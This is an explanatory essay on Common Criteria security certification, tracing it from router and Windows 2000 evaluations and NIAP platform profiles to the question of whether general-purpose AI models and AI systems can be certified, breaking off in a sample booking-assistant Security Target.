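# Security certification of general-purpose systems, from operating systems to AI models

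## What a security certificate says and how it is produced

In security certification of IT products, an independent laboratory checks a product against a written set of security claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The main international standard for this is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). A companion text, the Common Evaluation Methodology or CEM (ISO/IEC 18045), lists the checks evaluators carry out for each requirement. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States developed the Common Criteria in the 1990s, mainly so that a company selling to several governments would need only one evaluation. Vendors have since used it for smart cards, firewalls, printers, databases and operating systems. In 2026, sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable list that researchers compile, held 6,995 records.

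Since April 2024, the ISO/IEC working group responsible for the standard has been studying how evaluators might apply or extend it to AI, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026). Whether evaluators can do so depends on the details of the method, above all on the kind of claim a laboratory can test.

### Buyers, vendors, laboratories and schemes

An agency that needs a router or a firewall cannot practically audit the product's internals, so, as Patel (2026), in *SoK*, observes, it relies on certification instead. Patel evaluated network and server products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and writes about the ways in which evaluations go wrong. The governments' own text of the standard, CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), gives a similar reason in more general terms: many owners of valuable information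 lack the expertise or resources to judge a product's protections, and do not always want to depend on the developer's word. (The CCMB is the board that maintains the text.)

Such an owner needs to know that the protections are sufficient, meaning that they would stop the threats if they worked as the vendor claims, and correct, meaning that they do work that way. Evaluators determine sufficiency largely by argument on paper and correctness largely by inspection and testing. A reader who sees only the word "certified" may easily assume that testing established both.

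The vendor writes down its claims, assembles the design documents and manuals, and chooses and pays the laboratory. The laboratory, which must be accredited, sets up the product, tests it and writes a technical report. A national scheme reviews that report and issues the certificate. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the scheme, and a product must be certified against its published requirements to be sold for national security systems. More than thirty countries recognise one another's certificates, within limits, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). According to Patel, an evaluation commonly takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

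In the European Union, accredited certification bodies, some of them private companies, now do the reviewing under a single scheme, the EUCC. *One Year of EUCC*, by atsec, one of those companies, reports that the older national schemes lost the power to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which created the EUCC, forbids vendors from certifying their own products. It allows a certificate only when the laboratory has finished without objection and the certification body has verified that the laboratory's reports agree with the evidence.

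### From threats to tests

Every evaluation checks a product against a document called the Security Target, in which the vendor states its claims about that product. The document's parts form a chain, which can be followed using a simple example: a router that staff administer over the network from another building.

The Security Target begins with the security problem, which consists of threats, organisational security policies and assumptions. CCMB defines a threat as an adverse action that an agent performs on an asset. For the router, one threat is that somebody on the network between the two buildings reads the administrators' traffic. Organisational security policies are rules that the owner or a legislature imposes, such as a requirement that all products in government use follow a national standard for generating passwords. Assumptions are conditions on the surroundings. The vendor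 might assume that the router is in a room with restricted access and that its administrators are trained.

Evaluators accept the assumptions without testing them, so CCMB permits assumptions only about the product's surroundings. If a vendor could assume that the product behaves well, there would be nothing left to evaluate. Evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, but the standard does not cover how the vendor arrived at its list of threats. CCMB takes the problem statement as given, but warns that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of that statement.

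The vendor then describes a solution in ordinary language, divided into security objectives for the product and security objectives for its operational environment. For the router, one product objective is to keep all traffic between itself and the administrators' machines confidential. One environmental objective is that the organisation shall restrict physical access to the router, and the laboratory does not examine whether anyone achieves it. The vendor has to show that every objective addresses some threat, policy or assumption, and that every threat, policy and assumption is addressed by an objective. The vendor must also justify these matches in writing, because matching an objective to a threat does not prove that achieving the objective would defeat the threat.

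Objectives in ordinary language are too loose to test, so the vendor translates the objectives for the product into security functional requirements. These come from a catalogue of standard sentences with blanks and multiple choices. One sentence requires the product to detect when some number of failed login attempts has occurred, and the vendor fills in the number, say three. Another, in an example from CCMB, requires a trusted communication channel and offers a choice of IPsec, SSH, TLS and HTTPS. Choosing a protocol can mean the vendor must add requirements specific to it. The common wording makes the claims precise and lets a buyer compare two Security Targets by different authors. The vendor does not translate the objectives for the product's surroundings, because nobody will evaluate the surroundings.

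Security assurance requirements specify what the evaluators must do to gain confidence that the product meets its functional requirements. They may require testing and an examination of the design, the source code or the physical security of the development site. The requirements selected must fit the problem. CCMB gives the example of an inconsistent Security Target that describes very capable attackers but requires little or no vulnerability analysis.

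Once the claims are settled, the evaluators install the product by following the vendor's manual. They test the functions and search for known weaknesses. They then try to exploit those that might apply, up to a stated level of attacker effort, known in the standard as attack potential. They record a verdict and evidence for each check in a technical report, which goes to the scheme. The public normally sees the Security Target and a shorter certification report, but not the technical report.

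According to CCMB, there is assurance that the threats are under control and the policies are in force if the product satisfies all its functional requirements, the evaluators have met all the assurance requirements, and the product's surroundings achieve all their objectives. The laboratory and the scheme work on the first two conditions, and the buyer is responsible for the third.

### Profiles, boundaries and configurations

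A Protection Profile sets out threats, assumptions and requirements for a category of products, such as network devices, without referring to any vendor's design. Groups of buyers, vendors, laboratories and academics write these profiles. A vendor can claim in its Security Target that its product conforms to one, instead of writing every claim from scratch.

The Security Target must also define the boundary of the evaluation. The part of the product inside the boundary is the target of evaluation, and everything outside it, including the rest of the product, belongs to the operational environment. CCMB allows the target to be a complete product, a component or several products together, provided that nobody presents the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. For example, an operating system may need a firewall in front of it. The evaluators of the operating system assume that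 the firewall works, although another laboratory may evaluate it.

Where the vendor draws this boundary affects how much of the product is evaluated. Patel describes Security Targets that leave user authentication to a company-wide directory outside the boundary, so evaluators assume that authentication works instead of checking it. Each such delegation may be reasonable on its own, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. If the boundary is too wide, the vendor must supply design evidence for bundled components that other companies made.

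An operating system or a router has many settings inside the boundary, and some combinations would break the security claims. The manual for the certified product therefore restricts the administrator to one configuration, or to a few whose differences do not matter for security. The certificate applies only to this evaluated configuration. Patel reports that the instructions for setting it up are usually in a special supplement, separate from the ordinary manuals, and that administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Some settings are lost when the device restarts, so evaluators reboot it and check them again.

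### Assurance levels and exact conformance

Schemes use this framework in two ways. The older one grades the depth of the examination by seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each a predefined package of assurance requirements. At EAL1, evaluators do little more than test the functions; at EAL4, they also review the design methodically; at EAL7, they expect a formally verified design, with mathematical proofs. A higher level means a more rigorous check of the claims but doesn't add any, so a product with few security functions can hold a higher level than one with many.

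*Current certifications*, published by Combitech, a Swedish firm that certifies under the new EU rules, has two entries from 2026 for the same two models of Kyocera office printer. Both are at EAL2 with an added requirement on fixing flaws, so a buyer who looked only at the level would see no difference between them. However, one is for conformity to a published profile for printers and copiers, while the other involves no profile, so Kyocera itself chose the functions that the evaluators check.

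The newer style is exact conformance. The vendor may take requirements only from the profile, must include all the mandatory ones, and may make only the choices that the profile leaves open. The evaluators may not go beyond the profile either. In practice the profile also comes with published test steps for each requirement, so every product in the category undergoes the same tests. CCMB keeps two looser relations as well: strict conformance, under which a Security Target may add to the profile, and demonstrable conformance, under which it may offer an equivalent or more restrictive solution. The United States has replaced assurance levels with exact conformance, while much of the world still uses the levels.

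According to Patel, exact conformance to a profile makes products in one category comparable but gives up the graded depth that the EALs provide. A profile also means the vendor no longer decides what is tested. In an EAL evaluation, the vendor writes the test plan, and the evaluators measure its coverage against the vendor's own specification. The EUCC adds its own labels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on the depth of the vulnerability analysis.

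The current edition, ISO/IEC 15408:2026, came out in May 2026, except for the part containing the assurance packages, published in April. The changes to the general model are modest. ISO/IEC (2026) lists revised terminology, better-aligned rules for claiming conformity to packages, a more accurate treatment of some modular profiles, and corrections.

Schemes nevertheless still use the previous edition, CC:2022. EU law names that edition, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the EUCC in several respects, did not change the definition. Combitech's 2026 entries also cite CC:2022. DSC iTC (2026), a technical community that maintains one of the profiles, was still amending that profile on 29 May 2026 to match corrections to the 2022 text. The last changeover was slow. CC:2022 appeared in November 2022, and CCRA's *Transition Policy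 to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) accepts, until the end of 2027, Security Targets based on profiles from the version before it.

### A worked example: testing a list of encryption suites

Suppose the router's vendor has chosen TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, for its trusted channel. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which one machine offers a list of cipher suites (named combinations of cryptographic algorithms) and the other picks one it supports. The Security Target has to list the suites that the router supports, and the vendor lists twelve.

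The evaluator puts the router in its evaluated configuration and connects to it from a test machine that offers only the first suite on the list. Captured network traffic shows whether the router completes the handshake with that suite. The evaluator repeats the test for each of the twelve suites. In Patel's example, the router negotiates only nine. The laboratory is looking for an exact match between the suites claimed and the suites observed, so three are missing. Accepting anything outside the claim is a greater security concern, because what the router accepts may be weak. Patel mentions devices that silently accept an old version of the protocol that the vendor claims they reject.

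Patel thinks vendors rarely mean to claim suites that their products lack. Somebody copies the Security Target from an earlier product or writes it from a specification sheet, or following the instructions for reaching the certified configuration turns the suites off. After a mismatch, testing of that requirement stops, the vendor amends the Security Target, and the review of the document reopens. The vendor can add the three suites to the software or, if the profile makes them optional, remove them from the list. If the vendor removes them, the router passes with no change in its behavior, because the evaluator judges whether the device matches the document.

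The procedure works because the claim is a list. For each entry, the evaluator can construct an input and check whether the router responds as expected. The evaluator can also test the claim that the router accepts nothing else, because TLS identifies every suite by a two-byte code and there are only 65,536 of them. If the vendor claimed only that the router "uses strong encryption", the evaluator would first have to turn the phrase into a list of algorithms and key sizes. The functional requirements exist to force that step.

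Evaluators check requirements one at a time, so they mostly leave interactions between functions untested; twenty on-off settings alone give more than a million combinations. Refusals are also harder to document than successes. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted channel, the traffic capture shows that the connection closed but not why, so the record depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

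### What the certificate asserts

According to Patel, the certifier asserts only that an accredited laboratory used the CEM to examine a specific version and configuration of the product against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a scheme reviewed the laboratory's work.

The certifier does not assert that the product is free of vulnerabilities, and researchers have found serious ones in products with high-level certificates. The certificate also does not cover features outside the boundary, other settings or the next software version, so a product can be certified even if nobody examined the features its customers use most. The depth of testing varies between requirements, and the certificate does not record these differences. Patel found that testing a device is routine when it receives connections, because the evaluator controls the machine at the other end, and much harder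 when it has to initiate them.

EU law makes some of these limits binding. The certificate or the certification report must state unambiguously whether it covers the whole product or only parts, and the vendor may advertise the product as certified only within that scope. Units that the vendor sells with reference to the certificate must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. A certificate normally expires within five years. Since the December 2025 amendment, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, must also publish each certificate's Security Target, on the grounds that readers need it to understand the scope.

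Buyers also have to check certificates themselves. *Common Criteria*, from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, advises them to obtain the vendor's certificate and check it against the international list, and refers them to the Security Target and certification report for what the evaluators examined. The standard itself warns that applying it to irrelevant properties or inappropriate products can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

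### General-purpose AI models and AI systems

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group that writes the standard, has not settled whether AI is an appropriate product in this sense. The present idea of a target of evaluation presupposes a product installed on the customer's premises, and the group counts AI and cloud services among the cases that do not or might not fit. One remedy it is considering is to redefine "target of evaluation". Patel's doubt is about the requirements. The behaviour of a machine-learning component is a function learned from data, with no list of entries to go through, and it is unclear what a functional requirement should assert even for a classifier, which only sorts its inputs into categories.

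An AI model is a large set of numerical parameters, produced by training, and a program that uses them to compute an output from an input. A classifier performs one task, but a general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different applications. The same model may translate a contract, find an error in a program or explain a chemical reaction, depending on what the user types.

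An AI system is a product that someone builds on a model. It includes the model, the user interface, the developer's standing instructions, any input and output filters, the databases and tools the model can use, and the controls on who may use the system. A bank's customer-service assistant and a programmer's coding assistant are separate systems that may run on the same model. A vendor could draw the evaluation boundary around either system or around the model alone. For the bank's assistant, the vendor could write down an intended purpose and a fairly short list of functions. The model alone has no such list, and the same text interface carries both requests that its developer welcomes and requests that its developer wants it to refuse.

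## How operating systems and computing platforms were certified

Operating systems, like the general-purpose AI models that came after them, have no short list of functions, because they run whatever programs people install. The United States Department of Defense published criteria for rating their security as early as 1985. Later, the certification of Windows 2000 under the Common Criteria started a debate about how much a security claim about such a product means.

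### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, NIAP, the American scheme, certified Windows 2000 at EAL4, with an added requirement on fixing flaws. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered "the broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system so far, after a multiyear, multimillion-dollar effort. The laboratory Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) had checked the product against the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999). The agency derived this profile from class C2 of the 1985 criteria, which it was meant to replace. Microsoft also submitted features that CAPP does not require, such as file encryption and virtual private networks.

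NSA derived CAPP's objectives from three organisational security policies rather than from threats, which CAPP does not list. Under these policies, only authorised people may use the system, they may read, change or destroy protected information only if they need to know it, and they are accountable for what they do. To enforce this, the operating system has to check who is logging in, let users specify who may open which files, and keep a log of security-relevant actions. It also has to ensure that nobody can recover one user's data from memory or disk space since given to another user.

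The profile makes seven assumptions about a system's surroundings. The computers are in a building with controlled access, and nobody without authority physically modifies them. Competent people manage the system, and its administrators are neither careless nor hostile. Authorised users cooperate. Every other system it communicates with is under the same management and security rules, and all connections to peripheral devices stay inside the building. NSA considered the profile's protection appropriate for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" facing inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It did not intend the profile for places where hostile, well-funded attackers were a concern.

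NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes the users a little differently. It also expects a "relatively benign environment", in which everyone is cleared for all the information on the system, but adds that users may not be trustworthy and may try to get around the controls. The two descriptions are probably compatible if the expected offender is a curious employee rather than a professional intruder.

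SAIC's evaluators installed the product in five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (the server that manages a network's accounts), and ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each. Microsoft had built its tests around the interfaces that programs use to request operating system services. Its engineers identified the security checks and effects of each interface and wrote tests for them. The evaluators added their own tests, some of them in areas where they thought Microsoft's coverage was weak. The certificate applies to three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one named fix, on listed Intel-compatible hardware.

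Microsoft's Security Target omitted two of CAPP's requirements, and NIAP had to decide whether the product conformed anyway. The first was to let administrators choose in advance which events to record. CAPP lists both this and searching a full log afterwards as ways to find the relevant events, but Windows 2000 offered only the search. NIAP ruled that either method was meant to be enough, but that the standard's format had provided no way to write "or". The second requirement was to test the underlying machine on which the security functions depend. Microsoft and SAIC argued that there was no underlying machine because the hardware was inside the evaluation boundary, and NIAP agreed after considerable discussion. Both rulings are defensible, but a buyer would have had to read the appendix of the validation report to learn of them.

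### Shapiro's criticism

Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, responded to the announcement with an essay that appeared in full in RISKS Digest (2002), a forum on computer hazards. He wrote that security experts had for years called Windows security hopelessly inadequate, and that a rigorous government certification now confirmed it.

Shapiro's main objection was to the requirements. He argued that an assurance level is useless to a buyer who does not know which requirements the product met. He imagined a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could write a program that very reliably paints it red and have that program evaluated at EAL4. For Windows 2000 the requirements were mainly CAPP's, and he translated NSA's description of them into practical advice that few offices in 2002 could have followed. Users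 should not connect the computer to the Internet, run e-mail, or install software unless they trusted its developer completely. He thought the last condition probably ruled out a word processor, since Microsoft had several times accidentally shipped CDs with viruses on them.

Shapiro also objected to EAL4 because, he wrote, evaluators at this level do not have to examine the software at all. He compared the evaluation to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork is complete but never checks the numbers. He did not single out Microsoft, however. CAPP was the most complete profile for operating systems then available, and he thought commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect, though harder to break into.

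Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 under CAPP, although NSA had set the profile's assurance level at EAL3. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, Luman (2002) explained that a profile specifies only the minimum level, and that most commercial Unix vendors with an old C2 rating were also obtaining EAL4 with CAPP. In the same thread, Shapiro (2002) doubted that CAPP's requirements could support an EAL4 result, but warned that he might have misunderstood. Luman's reading fits the standard better, since a higher assurance level adds no claims.

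Shapiro (2002) was also less critical of EAL4 on the mailing list than in his essay. He called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 significant because at EAL4 the evaluators read the design documents and check whether they address the profile's requirements. He was no less critical of the profile. NSA had described the risk to the assets as "moderate", and he advised reading this as "low" because the term came into use when computers were not routinely on the Internet.

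EAL4 was a natural stopping point for a commercial operating system. Microsoft's *Overview*, a paper for customers, explains that the three levels above it are for products built with specialised security engineering. A message in *Windows 2000 declared secure* adds that countries recognised one another's certificates only up to EAL4. The level therefore did little to distinguish one commercial operating system from another.

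### What the defenders answered

Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, correctly disputes Shapiro's claim that nobody has to examine the software. At EAL4, the evaluation methodology requires evaluators to analyse a subset of the implementation, which means some of the source code, and to enlarge the sample if they find cause for concern. They also run independent tests, visit the development site and look for vulnerabilities that an attacker with low attack potential could exploit. Still, the evaluators decide how much code to read. Jarvis repeats an estimate of 60 million lines for Windows 2000, and they can hardly have read more than a small part of it.

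Jarvis and Shapiro mostly agree about the requirements. Jarvis accepts that CAPP is not enough to protect a computer on the Internet, but questions whether anyone ever claimed it was. He thinks buyers should start by comparing the Security Target with their own needs, and argues that the framework is not to blame if people compare products by assurance level alone.

This is a fair account of what a certificate means, but it does not excuse the way Microsoft presented this one. The company's announcement mentions neither CAPP nor its assumptions, but quotes the chair of the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board as saying that the certificate gave customers "a higher level of assurance". Microsoft's longer paper names the profile and says that certified products can have vulnerabilities, but leaves out the assumptions of cooperative users and a single management. *Thoughts on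 Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, says that CAPP's many requirements for audit records, user authorisation and documentation are probably not what people first imagine when they think of a "secure" product.

Peter Neumann, the moderator of RISKS Digest, used voting machines as an example of how a certificate can be applied outside its assumptions. The 2002 federal voting system standards exempted commercial off-the-shelf software from inspection. He wrote that the maker of a voting machine that ran on Windows 2000 could therefore claim Common Criteria compliance even if the machine was full of security flaws.

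The dispute did not change what vendors did. According to Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification*, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 also had certificates at EAL4 with additions by December 2005. In *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification*, Schneier (2005) asked whether the certificates proved Microsoft's commitment to secure software or only that the level was not worth much. CAPP remained valid until December 2009, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

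### A profile for the machine underneath

The boundary around Windows 2000 included both the operating system and the hardware. NIAP now has a separate profile for the hardware, the *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2022), which applies to servers, desktop PCs, laptops and tablets. It covers their physical components and their firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine and controls its devices). NIAP calls everything that runs on top, including operating systems and applications, "tenant software", and the profile's boundary excludes it.

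The profile has nine threats. For each of them, NIAP names one or more objectives that the platform or its surroundings must achieve.

| Threat | What an attacker might do | Main answer in the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical attack | Probe or manipulate the hardware | Tamper detection and protected debugging ports in five use cases; a guarded location in the others |
| Side-channel leakage | Work out a tenant's secrets from physical effects of the machine's operation | A means of fixing fundamental flaws, such as firmware updates |
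| Persistence | Gain a permanent foothold in the firmware | Firmware that can change only through a trusted update process |
| Compromised update | Supply a false firmware update | Checks that updates are authentic and authorised |
| Failed security functions | Exploit a protection that has stopped working | Detection of failed or degraded functions |
| Attack by a tenant | Use software on the machine to alter the firmware | Security services for tenants and support for keeping their workloads apart |
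| Network attack | Reach a management component through the network | Encrypted and authenticated connections |
| Unauthorised reconfiguration | Switch on dormant parts or change how the machine starts | Authentication of administrators before any change |
| False administrator | Defeat or bypass the administrators' login | Rules for authenticating administrators and managing their sessions |

NIAP narrows two of these threats in ways that matter for general-purpose machines. The persistence threat excludes an attacker permanently present in the operating system, because the operating system is not part of the product. Direct attacks by one tenant on another are also out of scope.

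There are also nine assumptions. The machine is in a protected place, except in the five use cases that require it to resist physical attack. The administrators are trustworthy. The product's developers, builders and component suppliers are not hostile. The manufacturer's root signing key, which vouches for its firmware, is secure. Somebody sets the machine up correctly at the start, the manufacturer issues updates in good time and the administrators install them. In most settings, the users who are physically present are not trying to subvert the machine. The roots of trust, the few components on which all other integrity checks depend, contain nothing malicious. NIAP says it assumes this because nobody can verify their integrity.

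A buyer might well consider some of these the most important things to check. The profile's justification for them is also weak. For seven of the nine, NIAP cites the same objective for the operational environment, that the administrator is neither careless nor hostile. That makes sense for the initial configuration, but an administrator can't secure the manufacturer's signing key or keep hostile people out of its development team.

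The eight use cases cover servers and portable computers (each with a basic and an enhanced version), office desktops, devices for military use in the field, Internet-connected devices without a human interface, and laptops or tablets in a Defense Department program that protects classified information with commercial products. They differ mainly in where the machine is and how well it is guarded, and none is defined by a purpose such as bookkeeping or medical research. NIAP adjusts the requirements accordingly. For an office desktop, it adds only logging to the mandatory requirements. For a server in a poorly protected place, it adds physical protections and no longer assumes that the surroundings provide them.

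Version 2.0 of the profile took effect on 22 April 2026. According to sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 2.0*, the names of the nine threats and nine assumptions are unchanged, and attacks between tenants are still out of scope. It follows the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria and includes encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

A certificate under this profile therefore covers the platform's self-protection and a few services it provides to tenants, such as generating random numbers for encryption, storing their keys safely and helping operating systems start securely. NIAP says these services are meant to "help tenants help themselves". The laboratory's verdict does not depend on whether the customer later runs payroll software or a password cracker.

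### The operating system as a tenant

NIAP's profile for general-purpose operating systems starts at the upper boundary of its platform profile. The platform profile's glossary defines a general-purpose operating system as one that supports a wide variety of workloads, typically with third-party applications, multiple users, and security separation between those users and their resources. A recent example, listed in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, is Oracle Linux 9.3, which was certified in February 2025 against version 4.3 of the operating system profile and two packages of requirements for encrypted connections.

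The two profiles define administrators differently. Under the platform profile, a person who administers the operating system is an ordinary user, because the platform's administrators manage only the physical machine. Users usually log in to the operating system and not to the platform, so the operating system has to separate one user's files from another's. Neither certificate covers the third-party applications that staff use all day, which remain the responsibility of whoever supplies or installs them.

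### Enforcement apart from the programs

Nobody can test every program that a computer might run. CAPP and the later profiles therefore require a limited set of enforcement functions, such as logging in, controlling access and protecting the firmware, which work the same way whatever the programs do. The vendor makes its claim about those functions, and the laboratory tests them.

Suppose, for example, that a sales employee runs a program on Windows 2000 that tries to read the payroll file. The program cannot read the disk directly, so it has to ask the operating system for the file. According to NIAP, the operating system controls access by comparing the user's attributes with the file's. The user's attributes are an identifier, group memberships and any special privileges. The file's are its owner's identifier and usually a list of which users and groups may do what with it. If neither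 the employee nor the sales group may read the file, the request fails. The result is the same whether the program is a spreadsheet, a game or a virus, because the decision depends on the user, the file and the requested operation.

For this to work, programs must be unable to bypass the check or tamper with it. CAPP requires both conditions, under the names "reference mediation" and "domain separation". Windows 2000 relies on the processor for much of the separation. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor denies them certain instructions and most of the memory. The core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, without those restrictions. Each ordinary program also has its own address space, which keeps it out of other programs' memory.

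Because the access decision is separate from the program it governs, evaluators can test it without knowing what people will run. They create a user and a file, set the permissions, make a request through the interface and check whether the operating system refuses it. The list of interfaces is long but finite, like the router's list of cipher suites. Jarvis cites a count of over 3,000 system calls for Windows NT 4.0, an earlier version. Evaluators can ignore the unlimited number of programs that could make those calls, but they may not be able to narrow the testing of an AI model in this way.

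The set of functions is small, but a large amount of code has to be correct. Kernel-mode code can typically reach all of memory, and in Windows 2000 it includes the software for networking and devices. A flaw in the code for a network card could therefore defeat an access check that passed every test. Shapiro complained on the mailing list that vendors could get operating systems certified even though people already knew how to break into them. This can happen because the enforcement functions may behave as the Security Target describes when the evaluators call them, while an attacker gets in through a mistake elsewhere in the kernel.

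### Harm that was never part of the claim

Even a flawless access check protects users less than they might expect, because a program generally runs with the privileges of the person who started it. A virus in an e-mail attachment can therefore delete or send away every file that its victim may open, and the operating system is correct to allow each request. Shapiro's warning about untrusted software applies here, and he thought the most important security problems in Windows and Unix came from their design, not from programming errors. Jarvis agreed that computers on the Internet need mandatory access control, in which central rules restrict users and their programs regardless of what a file's owner permits. Such rules can limit what the virus reaches, but like ordinary file permissions, they don't control the purpose for which a program uses its access.

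The certification claim does not cover harm that someone does to other people with a certified computer. NSA's policies in CAPP protect the information and resources in the system. An employee who writes a blackmail letter on an office computer is an authorised user working on their own file, so the policies give the operating system no reason to block the letter. CAPP's accountability policy comes closest to addressing this harm, because an investigator may later find the employee's actions in the log. NIAP's platform profile lists only threats to the machine, its tenants and their data. The owner of a certified server can use it to run a fraudulent shop or attack another company's network without violating any requirement.

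There was little reason for these profiles to cover such harm. They were written for organisations that wanted to protect their own information and could leave blackmail and fraud to employers, the police and the courts. Requiring an operating system to prevent blackmail and fraud would also have undone the separation that made the evaluation possible. To refuse the blackmail letter, the system would have to read it and work out whether the user was blackmailing someone or writing the same letter for a novel.

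## The case that product evaluation cannot certify general-purpose AI

An operating system does not have to read a blackmail letter, because evaluators certify a fixed set of checks that work the same way for every program. Sceptics doubt that a general-purpose AI model has any comparable set of checks. Their argument, in its strongest form, has four premises:

1. A certificate covers only the claims listed in the Security Target.
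2. Nobody can list the functions of a general-purpose model.
3. Users reach its wanted and unwanted capabilities through the same text interface, so no boundary separates them.
4. An assumption that excludes a use protects nobody unless something enforces it.

If all four claims are true, a vendor can certify a few declared functions, but the certificate will leave out most of what the model can do, including its most dangerous capabilities. The vendor cannot draw the evaluation boundary around the harmless part, and can only assume that nobody will use the rest.

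Patel's work and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) provide much of the support for this argument, but neither goes as far as its conclusion. Patel describes an open problem in certification. Wang and colleagues write about AI regulation in general and do not discuss the Common Criteria.

### Only listed claims count

A certificate covers only the listed claims because evaluators judge a product only against its Security Target. Evaluators also search for unlisted weaknesses, and they might discover that a model gives dangerous advice. But the standard counts a weakness as a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to violate the functional requirements, so dangerous advice would not affect the verdict unless the Security Target included a claim about it. The search is also narrower than buyers tend to imagine. According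 to Patel, evaluations based on a profile consider only an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, and the methodology has no step for finding an unknown flaw.

A better objection is that a single claim can cover very many cases. The router's vendor listed twelve cipher suites and claimed that the router accepted no others, which ruled out the remaining 65,524 codes in one sentence. An AI vendor could likewise claim that its model never helps anyone build a weapon. This would be a listed claim, so the premise would still be true, but the evaluators would have to find a way to test it.

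### What cannot be listed

Developers do not train a general-purpose model for any one job. Wang and colleagues explain that a language model learns by filling in missing words, and that people later adapt it to particular tasks by giving it instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The original developers need not know how anyone will fine-tune it or why.

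Patel questions what a vendor could claim for a machine-learning component, and this doubt applies even to a classifier. People also discover failures in such components that no one specified in advance, for example when an attacker subtly alters an input or real inputs differ from the training data. Patel does not call the problem insoluble, and notes early work on keeping certificates current for systems that learn.

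The vendor of a spam filter can state its function, which is to sort messages into wanted and unwanted, but cannot list the verdict for every possible message. The vendor of a general-purpose model can list neither the model's functions nor its output for every possible input. The vendor could say that the model's only function is to turn text into other text, but a buyer would learn nothing from that.

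Operating systems show that an unlimited number of uses does not by itself prevent certification. Nobody could list the programs that people would run on Windows 2000, but the laboratory still evaluated it. Unlimited uses prevent certification only if the system has no smaller part that controls them and that evaluators can test separately. The sceptical argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about the interface.

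### One interface for everything

Windows 2000 could grant or refuse a program access to a file without considering what the program was for. But whether a language model should comply with a request depends on what the text of the request means, and often on facts the text does not contain. For example, a bank's fraud trainer and a fraudster could type the same request for a convincing fake invoice.

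Sceptics care about reachable capability, meaning anything users can get a system to do through their interface, whether or not the vendor declared it. A company may sell a model only as a translator, but if the model can also write malicious software and nothing prevents customers from asking for it, that capability is just as reachable as translation.

The premise that no boundary separates wanted from unwanted capabilities is too strong. A web server also receives harmless and hostile requests through one connection, and a filter can sort many of them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters for inputs and outputs. These measures form a boundary, but it depends on judgements about meaning, usually made by another machine-learning component whose behaviour the vendor can't list either. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) concluded that no method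 could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. The strength of current safeguards has to be measured and can't be inferred from the shared interface.

The premise is weaker still for systems that act through tools. To change a hotel reservation, a model must produce a structured call to another program that names the reservation and the change. That program can check the call much as an operating system checks a request for a file. A tool that can open any web page or run any code restores much of the difficulty, because the permitted calls can serve almost any purpose. The premise is therefore strongest for what a model tells its users and for what it does with very general tools.

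### Assumptions and enforcement

The Common Criteria allow a good deal of trust in people. According to a definition quoted in Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025), vendors and profile writers typically assume that administrators always follow the Security Target's policies, although the degree of trust varies. The profile for Windows 2000 also assumed that ordinary users cooperated.

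Such assumptions can be reasonable. In an office, locks, employment contracts and managers enforce them, even if the laboratory never examines these controls. The buyer can read the assumptions and make them true, and suffers most of the damage if they are false.

A public AI service differs in both respects. The company running it knows little about its users, and the people those users defraud with its help have never seen the Security Target. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, also warns that people use systems in unanticipated ways and that many harms appear only in interaction. Terms of use that forbid fraud offer some protection, because the company can close the accounts of people who break them. But this makes the company responsible for enforcing the exclusion, and the protection is limited by how well it can detect violations.

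The premise about assumptions therefore holds, but it shows only that enforcement is needed, not that it must fail. Together, the four premises support a narrower conclusion than the sceptics want. A certificate for declared functions provides little evidence about reachable capability unless the evaluators also test whatever is supposed to restrict it. Some products that contain a general-purpose model may still be certifiable in part.

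### A Security Target for a booking assistant

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier. The company adds a login, its own instructions to the model and a connection to its booking database. A much simplified Security Target might contain the following:

- **Functions:** The assistant searches the company's flights and hotels, makes, changes and cancels bookings, and answers questions about baggage and refunds.
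- **Assumption A:** Customers use the assistant only to plan and book travel.
- **Assumption B:** The supplier does not change the model without telling the company.
- **Requirement A:** The assistant shall show, change or cancel a booking only for the customer who owns it.
- **Requirement B:** The assistant shall refuse requests that have nothing to do with travel.

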